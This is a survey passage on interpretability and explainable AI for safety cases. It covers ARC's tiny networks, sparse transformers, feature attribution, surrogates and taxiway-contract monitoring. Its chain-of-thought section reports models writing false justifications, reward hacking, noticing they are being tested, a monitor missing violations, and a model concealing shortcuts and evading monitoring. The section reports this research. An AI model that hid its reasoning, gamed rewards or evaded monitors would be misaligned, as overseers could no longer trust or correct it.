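ARC wants to estimate a network's behavior from its weights, without running the network on samples. The estimate would come with no guarantee, so it wouldn't have to assume that the noise adds up in the worst possible way, which is the problem that undermined the shorter proofs. ARC tests the approach on very small networks, which it published as *AlgZoo*.

The smallest one it describes in detail has ten weights and reads two numbers. Its task is to find the position of the second-largest number, which here is simply the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads its input one item at a time and updates a state as it goes. A version that ARC built by hand has a state of two numbers, p and q:

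- After reading x, p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), so p − q is always x.
- After reading y, the new p is ReLU(y − p + q), which is ReLU(y − x), and the new q is ReLU(p − q − y), which is ReLU(x − y).
- The score for the first position is p − q, and the score for the second is q − p.

If y is larger than x, then p is positive and q is 0, so the first position correctly wins. If x is larger, the second position wins. This proves that the handmade network is always right unless the two numbers are equal. In the trained network, the second score minus the first is ax − by, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the weights and on which nodes are on. For the inputs where a and b need to be equal, they differ by about one part in 2,000. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

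ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 weights that does the same task for three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The next network it studied closely has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Researchers found what five of its 16 state nodes calculate, such as the largest number so far, but most of the other 11 have denser connections that they couldn't work out. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. Hilton (2026), a researcher at ARC, presented the same problem in a talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

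ARC has had more success with untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied layered ReLU networks with random weights. Their method passes a description of the whole input distribution through the network instead of individual inputs. For example, if the input to a single ReLU node follows a standard normal distribution, we can directly calculate that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while an average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. For whole layers, the method tracks averages, correlations between nodes, and further corrections for departures from a normal distribution.

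On networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes, the method's squared error was in some cases less than a hundredth of that of sampling with the same amount of computing. Its advantage grew for rarer events, where sampling is weakest. But training gives weights a structure that random weights lack, and the 432-weight network shows how hard that structure can be to handle even at a tiny size.

### Finite automata from recurrent networks

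A recurrent network is close to a transition system, but its state is a list of real numbers with an enormous range of possible values. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published a way to replace such a network with a finite automaton, a transition system with finitely many states, some of which mean that the text read so far is accepted.

The method builds on a classic algorithm for learning an automaton by asking questions. Suppose the network should accept strings with an even number of a's. It accepts the empty string and rejects "a", so the automaton needs at least two states. Reading "aa" has the same effect as reading nothing, whatever comes next, so "aa" leads back to the starting state. A few such questions determine every transition of a two-state automaton. The program then looks for strings on which the automaton and the network disagree, using a rough division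 of the network's states into regions. When it finds a disagreement, it either corrects the automaton or divides the regions more finely, much as Clarke's loop refines an abstraction after a spurious counterexample.

The method recovered accurate automata for small artificial languages. It also exposed errors in networks that had passed all their tests. For example, one network trained to recognize simple email addresses accepted short strings that plainly weren't addresses. The automaton describes what the network has learned, including its mistakes, so engineers can apply ordinary model checking to it.

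Extracting an automaton from a network works badly when the language has no small automaton. To check that brackets match, a machine must remember how many are open, so an automaton with ten states can't keep track of more than ten levels. On this task the method produced a series of automata that counted to increasing depths. A network whose errors follow no pattern may also need a huge automaton. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, every state needs 50,000 outgoing transitions. The search for disagreements between the automaton and the network isn't exhaustive, so finding none doesn't prove that they match.

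### Training networks to be sparse

In an ordinary network, almost every node connects to every node in the next layer. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with very few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to 0, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models.

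The models learned to continue Python code, and the study used 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well, removing nodes by freezing them at their average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall ability.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections (channels that carry numbers between parts of the network can also count as nodes). One node is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first node to find the mark and copies the second node's value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. More generally,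 the model could still do a task when everything outside the task's circuit was frozen, but it performed much worse when only the circuit was frozen.

The team also used a circuit that closes lists to predict when the model would fail. The circuit decides whether one or two brackets are needed by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 100 tokens give 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about inputs nobody had tried is better evidence than a good fit to the inputs used to find the circuit.

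The results cover little of what the models do, however. People interpreted circuits for only three tasks, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. The team has preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate between their activations, but the sparse model is again a substitute, and someone has to check how faithfully it represents the ordinary model.

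Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain a whole model instead of its behavior on selected tasks. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to describe those places. They checked the description by restoring the weight only where it applied. For example, if the model's error is 2.000 with the weight, 2.010 without it and 2.002 with the weight restored in the described places, the description accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. Restoring the weight everywhere else should barely reduce the error. They required a description to account for at least 75% of the effect, and repeated the check on ten pieces of text that the language model hadn't seen.

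In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights had reliable descriptions, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity helps a great deal, but at least 85% of the sampled nonzero weights in the sparse models lack a reliable description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters. Calculating the model's behavior would also require knowing what each weight does in those cases and how the effects combine.

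### Models with meaningful parts by design

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, begin with the diagram of a model instead of its weights. A diagram consists of boxes, which stand for processes, and wires, which stand for the variables that pass between them. A mapping M assigns a range of values to each wire and an actual process, such as a function or a table of probabilities, to each box. If g ∘ f means "f, then g", the mapping has to satisfy

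M(g ∘ f) = M(g) ∘ M(f)

Category theory, a branch of mathematics about processes and how they combine, expresses compositionality as an equation. Transformers satisfy this equation too, so satisfying it can't be enough to make a model interpretable. Tull and colleagues therefore add an interpretation, which links the wires and boxes in a model's diagram to human concepts. A wire might stand for brightness, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright. In a transformer, typically only the inputs and outputs have such meanings. A model is compositionally interpretable if it has a rich structure of parts with meanings. Examples include decision trees, causal models and language models whose diagrams follow the grammar of a sentence.

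Such models allow three kinds of explanation. Imagine a model that decides on loans:

- No influence: if no path of wires leads from the applicant's postcode to the decision, the postcode can't affect it.
- Diagram surgery: to find out what would happen if an applicant had no debt, we cut the debt wire, set its value to 0 and recalculate.
- Rewriting: if the box that combines two partners' incomes gives the same result in either order, we can swap them in the diagram, which proves that the order never matters.

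All three are derivations, so they hold for every applicant. But if a network learned the contents of the boxes, a wire labeled "ability to repay" might carry something else. Tull and colleagues leave open how to learn models with such meaningful structure from data.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test that regulators could apply. They draw the model as a graph of operations and divide it into pieces. Each piece needs a claim about what it does, in words the intended audience understands, and evidence for that claim. Each way the pieces combine also needs a claim and evidence. For example, if one piece calculates a risk from age and another calculates a risk from blood pressure, we still need to know whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks. A model passes if these claims cover every node and every combination and lead up to a claim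 about the whole model.

Merry and colleagues report a full explanation of PREDICT, a Cox model that clinicians in New Zealand use to estimate cardiovascular disease risk. A Cox model is a standard statistical formula that multiplies a baseline risk rate by e^(β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ), where the x's describe the patient and the β's are fixed numbers. A factor with β = 0.7 roughly doubles the rate for each unit, because e^0.7 is about 2. Combinations of factors are also simple to explain, because their effects multiply. If a second factor raises the rate by half, a patient with both has about three times the baseline rate.

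PREDICT is an easy case because statisticians chose a formula whose factors combine in a known way. The test would be harder for OpenAI's sparse transformers, because the quotation circuit explains only 12 nodes and a pass would require claims about all the nodes in the model. Merry and colleagues argue that a sparse neural network could pass even though a large regression model might not. The test can't prove a model unexplainable, because failing to find an explanation doesn't show that none exists. It accepts experiments as evidence if the audience does, so a model could pass and still behave unexpectedly on an unusual input. It also concerns only what the model calculates, so a fully explained risk model can still give patients the wrong risk estimate.

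### Whether the methods will scale

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is optimistic about theory but describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and more reliant on human judgment than on simple laws. Researchers in the field do not share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

Optimists can cite Gao and colleagues' finding that larger sparse models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to interpret. They can also cite Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method, which removes one bottleneck because it needs no human inspection of individual weights. Ladner and Althoff see checking further stand-ins mainly as an engineering task. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet" and is excited about its chances.

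The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights, while large language models have billions. ARC thinks researchers probably have to find it easy to understand networks with a few hundred weights before they can fully understand large language models. Partial understanding may come earlier, and it can already expose particular faults, as analysis of the list-closing circuit did.

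ARC's own approach may also succeed without producing an explanation that people can read. ARC wants an algorithm that exploits whatever structure a network has, and it says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for this. Engineers could then have a good estimate of how often a model fails without being able to identify any of its parts.

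## Weaker kinds of explanation and what they can support

Most explainable AI tools leave a network opaque instead of looking for its parts, and produce a separate account of its output afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. These tools are meant to help people understand the output, not to give engineers something to prove theorems about.

### Explanations defined by their audience

Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, count something as an explanation of one aspect of a system if any representative member of a target group who processes it comes to understand that aspect. They call a system explainable, for that aspect and that group, if something or someone can produce such an explanation. This can be the system itself, another program, or an engineer who writes a manual.

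Bohlender and Köhl give the example of a car's navigation system that sends the driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident between the two junctions. The message log would explain the detour to an engineer, but most drivers would need something simpler, such as an accident symbol on the map. The log and the symbol carry the same information. They require this information to be true, so an invented story about roadworks isn't a faithful explanation, even if it satisfies the driver. They also distinguish understanding from the feeling of having understood.

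Now suppose a neural network chooses the routes. Engineers can delete the accident message, run the network again and see that the new route stays on the freeway, so they know the symbol gives the right reason. The driver understands the detour, and the system meets the definition for that question. But nobody has a model that could be used to prove the network will never send a car into a closed tunnel. Model-based explainability is roughly a much more demanding case of the same definition, in which the system's behavior on every run must be explained to an engineer or inspector.

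Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, distinguish "interpretable" systems from "comprehensible" ones. Users can study mathematically how an interpretable system maps inputs to outputs. A comprehensible system gives users words or pictures they can reason about, even if its workings stay hidden. The paper compares this with a doctor, who gives a patient a few high-level findings but can take a colleague through the technical steps from test results to diagnosis.

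*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, August 2026) compares four earlier definitions and first loosens the requirement. An explanation only has to contribute to understanding, because people usually explain things in several rounds. After considering an ambulance driver who asks a traffic system for the fastest safe way through a junction, Leue and colleagues tighten the definition again, so that the information must be "provably correct" and must measurably help the recipient. By "correct" they mean that someone can deduce the explanation from provably correct models of the system and its context. The definition therefore requires a model again, and a network without a usable one would fail it. Leue and colleagues concede that nobody can make a model of the context completely correct.

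Researchers have little experience applying such definitions. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* reviewed 105 studies and found that most approaches were only concepts, with no standard way to evaluate them.

### Scoring the inputs

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in one output. A widely used method adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline, such as the training data. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the others have baseline values. With n features, the score of feature i is

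φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the amount that i adds once the features in S are in place. The first is the chance that exactly those features come before i if we add the features in random order.

An imaginary model estimates the risk of a lung disease as 1% for a person with no risk factors, 5% for a smoker, 3% for someone who has worked with asbestos, and 15% for someone with both. For a patient with both, smoking adds 4 percentage points if we add it first and 12 if we add it second, so its score is the average, 8. Asbestos adds 2 or 10, so its score is 6. The scores sum to 14, the difference between 15% and 1%.

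This is a fair way to divide 14 points, but it doesn't show how much lower the patient's risk would be if he had never smoked, which he is likely to ask. In that case the model would predict a risk of 3%, which is 12 points lower rather than 8.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorems cover methods with two properties:

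- Completeness: the scores always sum to the difference between the output and the average baseline output.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley's formula, has both. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

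Such scores can fail even for a model with a single feature. Suppose a network predicts the benefit of a drug at dose x as x(4 − x), and the baseline is a dose of 0. Completeness requires the score at dose 3 to be 3 × 1 − 0 = 3. A doctor might conclude that a higher dose would help, but raising the dose to 3.1 lowers the predicted benefit from 3 to 2.79. At dose 4 the score is 0, so the dose seems to make no difference, but lowering it to 3 would raise the predicted benefit from 0 to 3.

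Another network predicts a benefit of x. Its score at dose 3 is also 3, but for this network a higher dose does help. A rule that uses only the score must treat both networks alike. If it answers "a higher dose helps" with probability p, it is right about one network with probability p and about the other with probability 1 − p, so it does no better than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens for any sufficiently rich class of models, including ReLU networks of reasonable size.

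The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't apply to simple linear models, so it leaves open how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model many times, for instance at doses slightly above and below 3. They cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the trial's result. Dropping the requirement and recalculating would test this.

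### Heat maps that survive the loss of the network

For images, an attribution is typically a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and recalculated the maps at each stage. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains what it has learned should change.

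Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM produced practically the same maps throughout, in every architecture and dataset, while the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed. With Integrated Gradients, a person could still make out the photographed bird in the maps after several stages, but the signs of the scores were so scrambled that their correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost immediately.

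In another test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the label was unrelated to the digit. The team found such maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in a picture without using any network.

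*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly disputes these results, finding that they depend on the choice of images. It used pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided BackProp highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. So the method's maps can depend on the network. But with an ordinary photograph of one object in the middle, a researcher can't tell whether a sensible-looking map reflects the network or just the photograph.

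### A surrogate that agrees almost everywhere

Another option is to replace the opaque model with a simpler imitation, called a surrogate. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) describes several kinds. LIME fits a simple formula to the network's outputs near a single input, and Anchors finds an if-then rule that holds near that input. Model extraction trains a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the whole network.

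A local surrogate describes a system's behavior only around one input, whereas a safety property must hold on every run. Knowing that a car braked on one run because its network detected a child doesn't tell us whether it would brake for another child in a different coat. Explaining ten thousand runs still leaves the others unexplained, so like tests, such explanations can refute a safety property but can't establish it.

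A program can check an extracted decision tree for all inputs, but the result may not hold for the network. Suppose the tree agrees with the network on 99.9% of inputs, and dangerous situations make up 0.01% of inputs. Out of a million inputs, the two disagree on 1,000, and only 100 are dangerous. The tree could therefore be wrong about the network in every dangerous case, and even 99.99% agreement would not rule this out.

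Measuring the agreement more carefully doesn't help much. A random sample of 10,000 inputs contains one dangerous case on average and has about a 37% chance of containing none.

An abstraction includes every behavior of the system and possibly some the system lacks, so a proof that the abstraction is safe also applies to the system. A surrogate trained to imitate a network can miss behaviors the network has as well as add ones it lacks, so a safety proof about the surrogate doesn't apply to the network.

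The surrogate does support a statistical claim. If the tree provably never gives a certain bad answer, the network gives that answer on at most 0.1% of inputs, provided the sample resembles real use. For a network that makes ten decisions per second, this allows up to 36 bad answers an hour.

### Smallest changes that flip an answer

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have produced a different output. Jia and colleagues generated counterfactual explanations for a neural network that uses 25 features to predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, and removing it too late exposes the patient to complications such as pneumonia.

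For a 78-year-old woman, the network's score for continuing ventilation was 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means "continue". A program then searched for similar patients with a score below 0.5. One of its results was:

| Feature | Actual patient | Altered patient |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 24 | 26 |
| Pressure left in the lungs after each breath (PEEP) | 10 | 5 |
| Oxygen pressure in the arteries | 124 | 108 |
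| Test of breathing without support | No result | Passed |
| Ventilator mode | Full support | A different mode |
| Score for continuing | 0.93 | 0.44 |

Anyone can confirm this by running the network on the altered patient, which isn't true of an attribution score. But it is a fact only about the network, since entering "passed" for the breathing test would lower the score even if the woman couldn't breathe on her own. Jia and colleagues therefore offer such tables to draw a doctor's attention to relevant information, not as recommendations.

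They also use the table as evidence of robustness, because each of the three examples the program found changed at least five features. The search shows that changing five features can flip the answer, but it may have missed a smaller change that would do the same. A counterfactual can therefore refute a claim of robustness, but proving one requires a verifier. Jia and colleagues point out that a single patient can't show that the network is robust and that researchers need to examine many more.

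### What a language model writes about its reasons

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text can look like an explanation of the answer, and it is easier to follow than a table of scores.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tests whether models' written reasoning is faithful. The Brazilian business magazine Exame summarizes the design and results in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers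 instead of mentioning the hint.

Earlier findings were similar. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarizes work from 2023 in which two groups showed that a chain of thought is often a rationalization after the fact.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected in July 2026 that an explanation can leave out a hint without making up a reason. A hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them, just as a student who has glimpsed the answer may write a real derivation of it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The 25% and 39% therefore probably understate how much of the text is faithful. But the text still omits the hint, which is a problem for an inspector who wants to know everything that influenced the decision.

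A model's chain of thought can be very useful for catching misbehavior. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's researchers used one language model to look for reward hacking by another, meaning solutions that earn a high grade without doing the task properly. The monitor did much better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs. Reading the chain of thought can also reveal flaws in tests. Exame reports that six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected they were being tested in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI examined.

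Giving a monitor more text doesn't always improve it, though. In a simulation run by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation, and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or a reason for the decline. The institute warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Plausible reasoning in the chain of thought may also have made actions that looked suspicious on their own seem justified.

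A chain of thought can also become less informative during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that penalizing the reasoning made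 the model mention them less.

Suppose that one solution in ten takes a shortcut and that a monitor catches every shortcut the model mentions. At the start of the run, 1.2% of the solutions that pass the monitor take shortcuts, and at the end 3.9% do. The monitor would flag fewer shortcuts at the end, although the model had become worse.

Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of the safety report. It also considers monitoring the chain of thought one of its most effective techniques. These positions are compatible because a written plan to cheat is strong evidence of cheating, even if its absence proves little. The review adds that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade such monitoring when it has a motive to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. A monitor may therefore work best on tasks that a model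 can't do without writing out its reasoning.

### Sufficient reasons with a proof

Some explanations of a single output come with a guarantee. Bassan describes methods that look for a sufficient reason, a set of input features that guarantees the network's answer whatever the other features are. For a picture labeled "beagle", this might be the pixels of the dog's face, if the network would still answer "beagle" whatever the other pixels were.

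The search starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Suppose a fire alarm sounds when at least two of three detectors report smoke, and at the moment all three do:

1. Free detector 1. The other two still report smoke, so the alarm sounds whatever detector 1 reports, and it can stay free.
2. Free detector 2 as well. Only detector 3 is now certain to report smoke, so the alarm might not sound. Detector 2 has to stay fixed.
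3. Free detector 3 instead. Only detector 2 is now certain to report smoke, so detector 3 has to stay fixed too.

The result is "detectors 2 and 3 report smoke", and neither part can be removed. If the search had tried removing detector 3 first, it would have ended with detectors 1 and 2, so an output can have several correct explanations of this kind.

For a neural network, each step uses a verifier to check whether the label can change, so a picture made up of 3,072 numbers requires 3,072 checks. Bassan and colleagues save time by first building a smaller network that abstracts the original. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original, but it may be larger than necessary, so they gradually restore detail and free more features. They have also trained networks to output a small sufficient set along with each answer. More of these sets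 passed verification than sets from the usual post-hoc methods, and the networks' predictions were about as good. It is still not possible to prove that a set is sufficient for networks too large for today's verifiers.

A sufficient reason covers more than one run. "Detectors 2 and 3 report smoke" guarantees that the alarm sounds on two of its eight possible inputs. With the matching reasons for the other two pairs of detectors, it covers all four inputs that set off the alarm, so the three reasons together form a complete model of when it sounds. In principle, local explanations of an image classifier could be combined in the same way into a proof about all pictures, but nobody could collect enough explanations to cover the pictures a camera might take.

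The guarantee also covers only what the network answers, not whether the answer is right. If the network mistakes a wolf for a husky, a sufficient reason is a set of pixels that is enough to make it repeat the mistake.

### Where these explanations earn their place

Some questions are about a single run. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) lists people who might want an explanation, including mortgage applicants, hospital patients, accident investigators and courts, and purposes such as contesting a decision. An applicant might learn that the bank's model would have approved her loan if her recorded debt had been $5,000 lower. If the record overstates her debt by that amount, she has grounds for an appeal without needing a theorem about other applicants.

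McDermid and colleagues warn that such methods describe what influenced an output but don't provide good reasons for it. If the model gives a lot of weight to a postcode, the bank's staff still have to justify their choice of data and training. McDermid and colleagues also warn that explanations lead to unjustified trust when they seem more rigorous than they are.

Debugging doesn't require a complete explanation either, only a clue that engineers can follow up. Jia and colleagues were unsure whether to train their ventilator network on patients who had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal. They trained one network with these reintubated patients and one without, and picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained with the reintubated patients wrongly predicted that the test patient was ready to come off the ventilator.

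To find out why, the team used influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the network. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients who had needed the tube again. Among the most influential examples from that group, more were harmful than helpful, so the team kept the network trained without these patients. One test patient is weak evidence for this choice, but there was also a medical reason for it, since doctors may have taken these patients off the ventilator too early.

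Explanations can also help engineers find hazards. When Jia and colleagues averaged attribution scores over the whole dataset, the top features were how sedated the patient was, the oxygen content of the air supplied, and the ventilator mode. The ranking made medical sense because doctors consider similar things. But doctors choose the ventilator mode, and they may change it when they already expect a patient to recover. The network's predictions might therefore depend partly on the doctors' own judgment, and the network might do worse in a hospital with different habits. Engineers can list this as a possible hazard and test for it, even if the scores are not exactly right.

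Jia and colleagues found it reassuring that age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. Given Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems, a score near zero is weak evidence that a feature has no effect. A more direct test would be to change each patient's recorded ethnicity and run the network again.

In their partial safety case, Jia and colleagues use explanations to support three claims: that the choice of training data was appropriate, that the network relies on medically relevant factors, and that it is robust for one patient. They mark several other claims as unfinished, including general robustness. They conclude that explanations are valuable but can't assure safety on their own, and that clinical trials will often still be necessary.

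They also faced a choice between performance and simplicity. The standard measure of performance is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It was 0.923 for their network and 0.827 for logistic regression, a simple formula that people can read directly. This improvement may justify relying on post-hoc explanations if the network only advises a doctor, but they would be a poor substitute for the readable formula if the safety case needed a proof.

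### Medicines and trials

One objection is that a safety case doesn't need an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they had good reason to rely on it because it worked. On this view, a network that does well in a careful trial deserves the same trust as a drug that does, and a partial or misleading explanation adds nothing.

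This is a good argument against insisting on mechanisms everywhere. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a certain serious side effect, its rate can be put below about one in 1,000, by the same arithmetic as for failures per hour. That may be an acceptable risk for a sick patient. A hospital could compare wards that use the ventilator network with wards that don't, and it would learn more about patients' health from the result than from any attribution score.

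But a risk of one in 1,000 per decision is far too high for a network that makes ten decisions a second, because it makes 1,000 decisions in under two minutes. A drug also stays the same after its trial, whereas developers often retrain a network. Attackers look for inputs that make a network fail, but nobody searches in this way for patients who will react badly to a drug. The comparison therefore suits a network that gives a doctor advice once an hour much better than one that steers a car.

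## Systems that combine explainable parts with neural networks

A car that uses a neural network for perception still has brakes, a motor and ordinary control software, which engineers can model as a composition of transition systems. Only the network lacks a usable model, so engineers can keep the compositional model of everything else and replace the network in that model with something simpler. The replacement can be a contract, which is a condition on the network's outputs that is enough to keep the whole system safe, or a statistical summary of how often the network makes each kind of mistake. Engineers can also leave the network as it is and have a conventional program check each output before the system acts on it. Researchers have tried all three approaches on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway.

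### An aircraft that follows a painted line

TaxiNet is a 24-layer neural network that uses a camera picture of a taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the center line and the angle between the line and the aircraft's heading. An ordinary controller uses these estimates to steer. The system is safe if the aircraft never gets more than 8 meters from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

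In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues built one transition system for the controller of a taxiing aircraft and another for the aircraft's movement. They divided the taxiway into left, center and right bands, and the heading into left, ahead and right. At each step the controller commands a left turn, a right turn or no turn. If the aircraft points ahead, a right turn moves it one band to the right and leaves it pointing right. If it points right, a left turn points it ahead again, not turning moves it another band to the right, and a right turn exceeds the heading limit. The rules for the left are the mirror image.

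The aircraft starts in the center, pointing ahead, and stays there if the estimates are always correct. Păsăreanu and colleagues then allowed the estimates to take any value, because they could not model every skid mark, shadow and rainstorm that might cause errors. With this change, two wrong estimates are enough to cause an accident. If the network estimates that the aircraft points left when it points ahead, the controller orders a right turn, and the aircraft ends up in the right-hand band, pointing right. If the next estimate is "center, pointing ahead", the controller orders straight on and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

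A program can calculate exactly which sequences of estimates are harmless. It finds every run of the controller and the aircraft that ends in an unsafe state, and keeps only the estimates from each run. These sequences could cause an accident, and the contract permits all others. Computer scientists call this contract the weakest assumption, because it forbids no safe sequence. It serves as the ideal environment that Rushby wanted a program to help find.

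For TaxiNet, the contract is a transition system with seven states, while the controller and the aircraft together have 99. The seven states match the seven positions that the modeled aircraft can reach without breaking a limit:

| Aircraft's position | Safe orders |
|---|---|
| Center, pointing ahead | Any |
| Center, pointing left | Right, straight |
| Center, pointing right | Left, straight |
| Left band, pointing ahead | Right, straight |
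| Left band, pointing left | Right |
| Right band, pointing ahead | Left, straight |
| Right band, pointing right | Left |

The contract allows many wrong estimates. For example, when the aircraft is in the right-hand band and points right, the network may report "center, pointing right", because the controller still orders a left turn. The method also works with more bands. With 101 instead of three, the network has 303 possible outputs, and the program took 82 seconds to derive a contract with 301 states from a model with 92,709 states.

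Proving that the network satisfies this contract would require a model of the camera and of everything it might see. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider that infeasible, so they use the contract as a monitor that stops the system as soon as an estimate violates it. A model checker confirmed that the modeled aircraft always stays within its limits when the monitor is on.

The monitor receives only the estimates. It doesn't need the true position because, in the model, the aircraft starts at a known place and each order has exactly one result. A real aircraft may slip on a wet surface or drift in a gust, and the monitor would then apply the rules for the wrong position. The proof also doesn't cover what happens after the monitor steps in. Someone has to show separately that stopping, or handing control to a pilot, is safe at that moment.

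### Measured error rates

Worst-case assumptions about the network can't be used to estimate how often the monitor would stop the aircraft. In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, the slides for a 2023 talk, Păsăreanu replaces the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. The team ran the network on 11,108 pictures with known true positions and counted how often it reported each position. The table's size depends on the number of possible outputs, not the number of weights, so a probabilistic model checker can analyze the whole system.

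Păsăreanu and colleagues published such rates for one version of the network. When the aircraft points ahead, the network outputs "ahead" 67.5% of the time, "left" 30.4% and "right" 2.1%. When the aircraft is in the center band, the network gets the band right 96.2% of the time. From their table, we calculate that an aircraft in the center, pointing ahead, gets an unnecessary order to turn right in about 29% of steps. In the position that follows, only a left turn is safe, and the aircraft gets that order about 74% of the time. The modeled aircraft therefore has about an 8% chance of getting an unsafe order this way within two steps. With the monitor, it stops instead. Over longer runs, the chance of a stop approaches 100% for both versions of the network they compared, though more slowly for the more accurate one.

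These figures are a poor guide to how often a real aircraft would stop, because one wrong order in the model moves the aircraft a whole band, while a real controller could correct itself within a fraction of that distance. They are more useful for comparing networks or for trying a new controller with the same table.

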